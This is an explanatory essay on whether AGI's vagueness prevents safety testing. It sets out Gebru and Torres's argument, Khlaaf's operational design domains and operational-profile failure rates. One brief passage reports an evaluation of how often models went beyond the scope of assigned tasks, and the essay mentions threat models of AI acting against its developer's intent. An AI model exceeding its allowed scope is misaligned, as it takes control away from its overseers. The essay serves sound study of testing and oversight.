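# Is artificial general intelligence too vague to be tested for safety?

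## What AGI and safety testing mean, and how the dispute began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they are working towards one. The term has no agreed definition, and critics argue that this makes it impossible to test whether what the companies are building is safe. Safety researchers reply that they test particular systems for particular dangerous abilities, and that whether a system is called AGI makes no difference to the tests.

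Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, and it became the title of a 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, recounts this history. "General" distinguished the idea from the "narrow" AI of the day, programs that each did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the term to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a slight on everyone else's research.

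### Definitions in use

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) leaves out economic value and defines AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Goertzel and Pennachin define it as a system that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves complex problems of many kinds, and learns to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was built. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University mainly emphasize breadth. They argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics and do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

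In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) traced the disagreement over what AGI means to choices about what people value: whether economic worth is the right measure, whether a machine must act in the physical world, and whether it must think as people do or only match their results. Individual definitions also have gaps. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions and noted that the one Legg and Goertzel popularised, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

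A single laboratory can use more than one standard for AGI. Google DeepMind's definition appeared in a post announcing a safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025). The plan itself concerns a much stronger machine, one that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Legg, an author of both the post and the plan, has elsewhere set the standard at "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, said this subtly redefined AGI and moved the goalposts.

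Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, AGI had already existed for about three years. The two men's claims were premature by the charter's standard, since the public evidence did not show Astra beating people at most economically valuable work, according to Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026).

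There is no clear answer under Google DeepMind's wording, because somebody must first choose the tasks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicts in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that Astra will fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would disprove a claim that it matches people at all cognitive tasks, but not necessarily a claim that it matches them at most. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Goertzel has tried the model and finds that it does what he could do anyway, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

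OpenAI itself has moved away from its charter's definition. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman kept AGI as the company's mission but did not define it. At Astra's launch, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger, but Brockman said that this no longer applied. Other researchers have instead proposed definitions that can be scored. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, takes a well-educated adult as its standard.

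### What a safety test needs

In ordinary engineering, a safety test has five parts: a system, a use, a hazard, a measure and a pass mark. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. Engineers test a bicycle helmet, for example, by strapping it to a dummy head, dropping it onto an anvil and recording the head's acceleration. Under the US federal standard, the helmet fails if the peak exceeds 300 times the acceleration of gravity. A pass supports a claim about cyclists who fall off, but not about motorcyclists or climbers under falling rock, because the same helmet faces different hazards in those uses.

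Shah and colleagues' plan has a rough counterpart to each part for misuse, which is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

| Part | Bicycle helmet | Misuse of AI, in Shah and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|
| System | One model of helmet | An AI model, with or without its safeguards |
| Use | Cycling | A route to severe harm that a threat model describes |
| Hazard | A fall that brings the head onto the road | An attacker with access to a dangerous ability, such as hacking critical infrastructure |
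| Measure | Peak acceleration inside a dummy head | Score on a set of tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability |
| Pass mark | At most 300 times gravity | A score below the capability threshold, the level at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards |

The results then feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The two columns differ most in the row for use. A helmet maker writes down what the customer will do with the helmet, whereas the plan's threat models describe what an attacker might do with the AI. The plan excludes harm from plain mistakes, where a system does damage without any sign that it "knew" better. Shah and colleagues exclude it because they think standard safety engineering, including testing, can cut that risk drastically, and that severe harm is much less likely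 to come from mistakes than from misuse or from AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

A safety test can measure a specific hazard in a specific system without anyone deciding whether that system is AGI. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the scope of the assignment. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without its production safeguards, while Astra did so 0% of the time. The result covers only one kind of misbehaviour on one set of tasks, and comparing two models does not by itself set a pass mark.

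Testers also have to specify what counts as the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software and tools around it, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent.

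### Three meanings of "too vague"

The complaint that AGI is too vague to test can mean any of three things.

1. People do not agree on a definition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same word for different machines, so two claims about "safe AGI" may have different subjects.
2. The definition has a blurred border. People who accept the same sentence may still disagree about where AGI begins, because "most tasks" and "as capable as humans" leave room for borderline cases.
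3. The system has no stated use. Nobody has set down the tasks, users and conditions for which it should work, so a tester cannot tell which hazards to look for or what would count as failure.

Disagreement over the definition (sense 1) hinders research but doesn't prevent it. Researchers also disagree about the definition of "agent", a word for AI that acts on a user's behalf. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that the lack of a standard definition makes studies hard to compare and reproduce. They therefore sorted the existing tests under five separate properties, such as autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, which researchers can measure without first agreeing on what an agent is.

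A blurred border (sense 2) does even less damage, at least while AI systems are far from it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" and notes that love and justice are fuzzy too. The term was a useful guide to direction while every real system was far outside the cloud. Toner's complaint is that today's best systems are now inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Their abilities are also uneven, so the definitions no longer seem likely to be met at about the same time. As a result, the blurred border now causes practical disagreement over which systems count as AGI.

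Agreeing on what AGI means would still leave its use unspecified (sense 3). Suppose everyone accepted Google DeepMind's definition and a set of tests determined exactly which systems met it. A hospital considering a certified AGI for sorting emergency patients would still need to know how well it does that job with the hospital's own patients and staff. Burnell and colleagues, who propose tests of this kind, say that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will do in the setting where it will be used. Knowing exactly which system is being tested doesn't specify its use either. Everyone knows which model GPT-6 Astra is, but that doesn't narrow the range of jobs people may give it.

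### How the dispute began

By 2013, people often told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, that AGI is ill-defined, "so you can't really say much about it". MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) opens with this objection. Some senior figures in the field shared the doubt. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, from the same summer, quotes the AI scientist Alan Bundy's view that the concept of human-level machine intelligence is not "well formed". MIRI replied that people often do useful work on things they cannot define exactly, such as self-driving cars, and offered four possible tests of AGI. The hardest was whether machines could do the jobs people do for pay. MIRI's reply is a fair answer to the objection that AGI has a blurred border (sense 2). The question of a stated use hardly arose, because there was no general system to use.

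In 2023 and 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of the objection, arguing that engineers cannot test an undefined system for safety. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who also criticise the pursuit of AGI, listed them among sceptics who risk treating what they criticise as more uniform than it is.

In April 2025 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, raised this objection to Google DeepMind's safety plan, telling the news site TechCrunch that AGI was too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". Nolan (2025), *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, reports the answer of a Google spokesperson, who said that the plan could apply to more than one definition of AGI and that a strict one was "not central to our argument". This addresses the lack of agreement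 (sense 1), because people can use a safeguard that works under several definitions before they choose between them. It does not address the missing use (sense 3).

Astra's launch revived the argument. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition or measurement was stable enough to support the claim that Astra was AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called the term "very poorly defined".

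By December 2026, the dispute concerned products in daily use as well as a future machine. Astra is general-purpose AI, meaning existing AI that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. It browses the web, operates a computer, writes software and does scientific and professional work. OpenAI offers it to paying ChatGPT users and to businesses that want to build on it. Its abilities are uneven. AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems), 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalised and verified the proof. Subscribers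 can give Astra spreadsheets, legal questions or medical notes, whether or not anyone has tested it for those tasks.

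## The case that an undefined system cannot be tested

Makers of electronic components, by contrast, guide the choice of use by supplying each part with a datasheet, which lists what the part does, how it performed in tests and what conditions it can stand. Timnit Gebru, who designed circuits before she moved into AI, explained the practice in an interview for The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Students learn about idealised components that always work perfectly. Real ones do not, so standards specify that a part is fit for a railway, for instance, but not for a life-support system, and which tested qualities justify the difference. Engineers read the datasheet before putting the part into a design.

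Gebru said AI had nothing comparable: "You build the model and you just send it out into the world." She and several colleagues had proposed datasheets for datasets, the collections of examples AI models learn from, so that people could judge whether a dataset suited their use. With Meg Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team alongside her, she had also proposed "model cards", on which developers list a model's characteristics and the tests they have run on it. By 2022 she doubted that papers would change much, because a company that can put out a product in a month will not volunteer to spend three years on it. She compared AI companies to a drug company that avoids looking for side effects because it would then have to fix them, and she wanted a law that made them prove they had tested for harmful effects.

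A year later, Gebru gave an example of the information that is missing without a datasheet. In Reimagining the Internet's *Timnit Gebru*, a podcast interview, she recalled reading in OpenAI's documentation that its model understood language, with no mention of which languages. She said the model did not work at all in Tigrinya, her mother's language. A datasheet would have listed the languages, which is the first thing a clinic with Tigrinya-speaking patients would have needed to know.

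### The argument in five steps

Gebru and Torres turned this engineering habit into an argument against AGI in "The TESCREAL bundle" (*First Monday*, April 2024). (TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements that they say drive the pursuit of AGI.) They argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot appropriately test an undefined system such as AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes their reason that "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine what people should and should not use a system for when the system is claimed to perform any task. Gebru and Torres advise researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead, and to choose tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

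Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A safety test needs a specified use. Testers must know what a system is for, and in what conditions it should work, before they can say what counts as failure.
2. AGI has no specified use, because its makers intend it to do any task.
3. So nobody can design an appropriate safety test for AGI.
4. Nobody can make a system safe without being able to test it.
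5. So nobody can make AGI safe.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so the argument depends on its claims about tests (step 1), AGI's use (step 2) and safety without tests (step 4). Gebru had already stated the conclusion in a February 2023 talk at Stanford, where she called trying to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice", according to The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* (2023).

Much depends on what "undefined" means. The announcement of another of Gebru's talks, UC Davis School of Law's *#TeamHuman*, describes AGI as "an undefined system which seemingly can do any task under any circumstance". This makes more sense as a complaint that nobody has specified what the system is for (sense 3) than as a complaint about the word, since the second half of the phrase is itself a rough definition.

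### Why disagreement over the word is not enough

The argument would fail if its second step relied only on people's disagreement about what AGI means (sense 1). Suppose two laboratories test the same machine, one certain that it is AGI and the other certain that it is not. Each has the machine translate 500 sets of dosage instructions into Tigrinya and asks fluent speakers to count the translations that would lead a patient to take the wrong dose. The two laboratories get the same count. They would also get the same count if they agreed on a definition but the machine was a borderline case under it (sense 2).

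A sharper definition would not help the tester much either. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna, director of research at the institute Gebru founded, and the linguist Emily Bender describe a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. They observe that this is much better defined than most of the alternatives. An accountant could apply it, but a system could earn the money by trading shares, designing drugs or writing advertisements, and these jobs have quite different hazards. Both sides could accept this precise definition without anyone knowing what to test for.

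### Tests with and without a stated use

Gebru and Torres are concerned with tests that show what people should use a system for. Such tests need a specified use (step 1) almost by definition. For example, an engineer can't find out whether a part suits railways without considering railways.

The argument is weaker for a test of a single hazard. A battery maker can drive a nail through a cell to see whether it catches fire without knowing whether the cell will end up in a phone or an electric drill, because a fire is dangerous in both. The test has a specified procedure and hazard, but no specified use. A tester can look for a particular dangerous ability in an AI model in much the same way, without knowing everything customers plan to do with it.

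The nail test cannot show that the battery is safe in general. In a pacemaker, a battery that never catches fire could still kill the patient by running out early, and testers would have to know about the pacemaker to think of checking for that. So testers need to know what a system will be used for to show that it is safe to use, but not to show that it lacks a particular fault. Much of the disagreement between the critics and the safety researchers comes from confusing these two claims.

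### Whether AGI has to lack a stated use

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions support the second step of the argument, because they describe how much a machine can do but not how people will use it.

Some people who work on AGI safety concede the point. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, written by one of them who once worked at an engineering research firm, lists the habits that make engineered products reliable. One is to "understand exactly what the thing is supposed to be doing" in every situation that matters. It then considers an AGI told to found, grow and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did, and its answer to whether the owner could follow that rule is "No way." An owner who could write down in advance what the AGI should do in each situation would hardly need it. In such a case even a more careful company couldn't supply the missing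 specification, because people would want the AGI precisely for work that they can't specify.

But a machine that can do almost anything can still be limited to a few permitted uses. Gebru's own comparison is to a resistor, which can go into thousands of devices, most of which its maker has never heard of. The maker states the limits within which the resistor works, and the engineers who buy it decide whether their design stays inside them. A hospital could likewise buy a very general AI system for one job, put that job in writing, test the system on it and block everything else. Safety engineers call such a written limit an operational design domain. General systems therefore lack a stated use because of how companies describe and sell them. Companies could change this for many purposes, though not for running a company like Bezos's.

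The change is harder for AI than for resistors for two reasons. A resistor does one simple thing, so a few numbers describe its limits, while a language model's behaviour can vary with the wording of a request. The people who read resistor datasheets are also trained and answerable for what they build, whereas someone who types a question into a chatbot may have read nothing about its limits. Gebru passed on a third-hand story from social media about a doctor who assumed that a diagnosis from something like ChatGPT must be accurate. The mistake is plausible, and if a doctor can make it, a patient can too.

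### From untested to unsafe

The fourth step, that nobody can make a system safe without being able to test it, is the weakest as it stands. The safety of an untested system is unknown, which doesn't mean the system is dangerous. Engineers can also make machines safer without testing every use. A steel cage around an industrial robot protects the workers outside it even if nobody has listed every movement the arm might make. Somebody must check that the cage is strong enough, but the cage has a single, well-defined job.

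The first three steps imply that nobody can show AGI to be safe for everything people might do with it. Concluding that AGI is unsafe also requires a rule about the burden of proof, which Gebru's comparison with drugs supplies. Regulators keep an untested drug off the market, even though it may be harmless, because they put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Gebru told The Markup that she wanted the burden on AI companies too. Under that rule, a system that nobody has shown to be safe counts as unsafe.

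Whether to adopt the rule depends on who should bear the risk of a mistake. Most people would want it for a machine that sets drug doses, but few would want it for one that suggests titles for poems. A general system may do both. Defenders of the rule can argue that the strictest standard should then apply to the whole system, while opponents can argue that it should apply only where someone uses the system for dangerous work. With the rule added, the argument gives a reason not to release an AGI for every purpose at once, but it no longer shows that a safe AGI is impossible. That reason is enough to support Gebru and Torres's advice to work on defined tasks.

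### Systems already on sale

Gebru and Torres also apply the charge to existing systems. In a passage quoted by Jaiswal, they write that the quest for AGI has already produced "current (real, non-AGI) systems that are unscoped and thus unsafe". A system is unscoped if a company offers it without stating the uses and conditions in which it is meant to work. This part of the argument requires only that people can buy general-purpose AI and give it jobs for which nobody has tested it, so it doesn't depend on what AGI means or whether anyone will ever build it.

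Gebru told Reimagining the Internet that early language models served as components in systems built for something else. Google, for example, used them to help rank search results and to translate. The surrounding product defined the model's task, so a tester could check whether the search results or translations got better. She thinks the pursuit of AGI turned the component into an "all-knowing chatbot" sold in its own right. Public demand for chatbots might have led companies to the same product without that ambition, but testers would still have lost a defined task to test against.

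A system with a well-defined task can still be unsafe, as another of her examples shows. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" on Facebook, whose software translated it as "attack them", and police arrested him. Translation is about as well defined as tasks in AI get. That made the error easy to recognise afterwards for anyone who knew both languages, but the fluent wording gave no hint of a mistake to people who knew only one. Testers who know a system's scope know what to check, but they still have to check it, and to ask what readers will do with a translation as well as whether it is accurate.

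Gebru also objects to tests of current models for a reason unrelated to vagueness. A basic rule of machine learning is not to test a model on its training data, because it may have memorised the answers. If a company trains its model on most of the internet and keeps the details secret, outsiders can't tell whether an exam was in the training data. "What are you testing on then?" she asked. Larger datasets make this worse, because developers are less likely to document or understand them, as Jaiswal reports from the article. Testers can avoid much of the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private. The lack of a specified use is harder to solve, because somebody still has to decide what the new questions should be about.

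### The complaint about the word AGI

In *The AI Con* (excerpted in Live Science as *Foolhardy at best and deceptive and dangerous at worst*), Bender and Hanna focus more on the term itself, arguing that definitions of AGI are fuzzy at best and mainly serve corporate hype. They add that the definitions vary to suit the finances of whoever offers them, and that the vagueness helps companies avoid accountability. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI.

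*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, says that appealing to the lack of an accepted definition is "a very bad argument", because a property can be real even if it is hard to define. The review is right, and the example of the two laboratories and their Tigrinya translations shows that the same point applies to testing.

Hanna and Bender have a better argument, about how the term AGI affects people's reading of the evidence. Talk of AGI, they write, encourages people to believe that a program which is good at one thing, such as predicting the next word, can also do important social and economic work. They cite the suggestion by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that AI could solve the state's problems with traffic and homelessness. The danger is that the public takes a good test of one ability as evidence about another. Failing to say what a system is for creates this danger, and also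 the one that worries Gebru and Torres, that nobody can design the right test.

Bender applies similar reasoning to fairness. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a Northeastern University interview, she says that people who try to build something usable in all situations have set themselves "the impossible task" of making it fair in all of them. One reason is that fairness requires different things in different tasks. A program that recommends drug doses should sometimes take a patient's sex into account, but a program that ranks job applicants should not consider theirs. "Impossible" may be too strong, since a general system can treat the two cases differently if it correctly identifies the task. But testers would have to check separately every task in which unfair treatment could do harm. Bender doesn't exempt narrow systems, since she says that no dataset or model is completely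 free of bias and that developers can only reduce the harm.

In a more recent piece, Bender (2026) argues that definitions of artificial intelligence tend to fail unless they focus on specific technologies. In her account, the programs that fold proteins, play chess, translate and hold conversations are all separate and "purpose-built", and seem to be one flexible thing only because people use one name for them. If that were so, the testing problem would largely disappear, because testers could test each program separately against its own purpose. Her account is true of specialised protein-folding programs, but it does not fit a product like ChatGPT, in which one model translates, converses and writes software. The description of current systems as unscoped fits these products better, and it is more worrying for anyone who has to test them.

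### The reply from 2013

Luke Muehlhauser answered the complaint about definitions in two MIRI posts in 2013. He argued that exact definitions usually come at the end of research. Mathematicians used numbers for millennia before twentieth-century set theory let them define "number" properly. They also worked with the square root of minus one for two hundred years without knowing what it meant, because it shortened their calculations and gave correct results.

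Muehlhauser's main example was the self-driving car, which people have defined in various vague ways since the 1930s. It was unclear whether the term covered a car that followed a cable buried in the road, or a modified 1955 Studebaker that could brake for obstacles by itself but could steer only if someone had programmed each turn beforehand. In 1995, a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip. Engineers made this progress without settling what counts as self-driving. Muehlhauser still thought a term could be too vague, and wrote that it is useless "if it carries no information". He argued only that people can discuss AGI seriously before they have an exact definition.

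This is a convincing defence of research. The critics' best answer is that a safety claim has to be more precise than a research programme. Researchers can start with a rough idea and correct it as they go, and if it turns out to be wrong, they have mostly lost time. But other people rely on a safety claim before they know how things will turn out. Unless it specifies which harm they can expect to avoid, and in what conditions, they cannot know when to stop relying on it.

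Muehlhauser's own example is the driverless car. Completing "98.2% of the trip" is impressive progress, but a passenger would want to know what happened during the other 1.8%, and on what kind of road. By 2013 Google's driverless cars had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they still struggled with difficult merges and snow. That record was good evidence about the roads Google had driven, but poor evidence about a winter in Minnesota. Muehlhauser acknowledged in a footnote that the engineers had used many precise measures, including accident rates and how often a car got stuck. Their concept was vague, but they measured particular cars in particular conditions. This supports his view that a vague concept need not prevent testing, and equally supports Gebru's view that a test result must be reported with its conditions.

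The tests of AGI that he collected differ in how much they would reveal about safety. In the "coffee test", a robot must enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee. The task and setting are clear enough, but a robot that made the coffee and scalded someone would still pass. The "employment test", which concerns paid jobs, comes from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. MIRI's post suggests making it exact by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. A driving exam is partly a safety test, because the examiner knows what the job is and what can go wrong in it. A company would meet much of Gebru's demand, however general its machine was, if it sold the machine only for jobs whose exams included such safety checks, and only after the machine had passed them.

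## The case from safety engineering: no safety claim without a stated use

Safety engineers already assess machines for one kind of job at a time, roughly as a driving examiner assesses drivers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a report for the software security firm Trail of Bits, applied this practice to general-purpose AI a year before Gebru and Torres published their article. It concerns models that people were already using, such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion.

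### From safety to a stated use

Khlaaf begins with the difference between a system that does what its designers intended and a system that is safe. Engineers write the intention as system requirements. A self-driving car, for example, must get into the correct lane before a turn. Safety means preventing the system from harming people or things around it, and it needs separate requirements because a car could get into the correct lane every time and still cause a crash on the way. For example, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

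AI developers often equate safety with "alignment", which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement because it describes what people want the system to do. Even if those values include not hurting anyone, Khlaaf argues, well-meant specifications still produce unforeseen harm, so somebody has to look for it separately.

Assessors list hazards and rate the risk of each. Khlaaf uses four grades of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and five of frequency, from improbable to frequent. In one worked example, a program that checks skin for cancer may miss a cancer on darker skin because its training data represent some groups poorly. Khlaaf rates this hazard as critical and probable. The developer reduces the hazard, rates it again and repeats the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

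Both ratings depend on how people use the program. The frequency depends on how many dark-skinned patients a clinic sees, and the severity on whether a doctor examines them anyway. Assessors therefore need an operational design domain, a description of the conditions and uses engineers designed the system for. The idea comes from automated driving.

General models came without a stated use. Khlaaf concludes that this "has rendered the evaluation of their risk and safety intractable", because the models have so many applications and each brings its own risks.

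Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain. Khlaaf therefore thinks it unproductive to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task.

The comparison makes a good case for setting limits, but limits are easier to write for aircraft. A certified airliner can fly routes its makers never considered, because the certificate covers ranges of weight, speed and altitude, and engineers can calculate how the aircraft will behave between the points they tested. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for how a language model will respond to requests it wasn't tested on.

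### What an operational design domain describes

Khlaaf proposes five categories for an AI system's operational design domain. The table applies them to the skin-cancer program and to another of Khlaaf's examples, in which a worker may suffer lasting distress from labeling hateful text about people who share their gender identity.

| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer program | Labelling hateful text |
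|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Human health | Marketing and advertising |
| Users and agents | People who build, use or oversee the system, or whom it affects | End user | Worker who corrects the model |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the hazard arises | Training data | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language and race | Race | Gender identity |
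| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, money and staff | Data | Staff |

Assessors are supposed to go through all the categories and consider how they interact. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 fields of application, 16 roles for people and 19 protected characteristics, which makes 5,168 combinations, not counting vectors or assets. Fixing the field of application cuts the number to 304. These counts include many combinations that assessors can dismiss quickly, but they also understate the work because one category can cover very different uses. "Human health", for example, covers both a program that books appointments and one that recommends drug doses.

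"Intractable" here means the job is too big to finish. Gebru and Torres make the stronger claim that nobody can design appropriate tests. Khlaaf's claim is easier to defend and allows for progress, since assessors can complete part of the job.

### The curse of flexibility

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, argues that generality also makes software dangerous because people stop understanding it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) borrows the phrase "curse of flexibility" from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the discipline that manages hazards across machines, people and organisations together. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can build, but programmers have no such limit and can keep adding functions until they no longer understand the software. When something goes wrong, a company under commercial pressure tends to add another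 layer of software instead of rethinking the design.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Leveson's 2012 finding that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The worst problems arise "when nobody understands what the software should do", or what it should not do. Dobbe sees generative AI as the extreme case, because even its developers understand little of how a large model works inside. They also expect other companies to build products on it, so they know little about the hospital or power station where it will run, and the people who work there have little say in what it does.

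Dobbe also warns against treating reliability as safety. A face-recognition system may work perfectly for a government that uses it to persecute a minority. And although weather forecasts for pilots are often wrong, flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. In Leveson's view, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and rules.

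Dobbe concludes from this, in a heading, that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The text under the heading is milder. Dobbe asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, answers "In some ways, yes", and suggests that simpler models may be the more logical choice in many safety-critical settings.

The heading is stronger than the principle justifies, because a model that nobody has shown to be safe isn't necessarily dangerous. Dobbe's advice to prefer simpler models depends on a separate claim, that engineers can understand and control them better. That is often true, but a hospital would also have to compare error rates, since a simple program that makes more mistakes could hurt more patients.

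### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about deliberate misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model writes the email without access to that page. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that "can't be used for bad things". They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, for instance in the scanners that check incoming mail.

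They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical advice, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply by Cullen (2024), objects to blanket statements, arguing that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the surrounding system. Given the exceptions, the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

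The phishing example shows that testers cannot certify a model as impossible to misuse, but they can measure how much it would help a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend measuring this, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

### How the mix of tasks changes the failure rate

Some of this argument can be put in numbers. An operational profile records how often each kind of task occurs when a system is in use. Testing by operational profile is established practice for conventional software and has the support of industry standards, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). The overall failure rate is a sum over the tasks:

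overall failure rate = (share of task 1 × failure rate on task 1) + (share of task 2 × failure rate on task 2) + …

Suppose a hypothetical model fails on 1 in 10,000 requests to draft a letter and on 1 in 50 questions about drug doses. The table gives its overall failure rate for two groups of users.

| Share of dose questions | Failures from drafting | Failures from dose questions | Overall failure rate |
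|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099 | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 0.000299, or about 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.01005, or about 1% |

The model is the same in both rows, but the second group encounters failures about 34 times as often. A company could truthfully advertise a failure rate of 0.03% to the first group, but a clinic that relied on that number would be badly misled.

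*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point with a real model. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were like the first set and the rest like the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. A user with the opposite mix would get about 59%. The scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025), which defines reliability as the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile.

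The sum treats every failure as equally bad. Risk also depends on severity, so an assessor would give a wrong dose more weight than a clumsy letter. If a wrong dose counts as 100 times worse, dose questions account for over 99% of the first group's risk, even though they make up only 1% of its requests.

Khlaaf does not use this calculation and objects to measuring software safety by random failures. A metal part may break at random, but a software fault causes a failure whenever its trigger conditions occur, and only a design change removes it. Zhao accepts this for conventional software but points out that assessors don't know which requests trigger faults or what users will send next. Probability can describe that ignorance even if nothing in the program is random.

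A low overall rate still doesn't establish safety, as Zhao also says. An average can hide a rare and deadly kind of failure, and attackers, unlike average users, will repeatedly send the model whatever requests it handles worst.

### How many tests a safety claim needs

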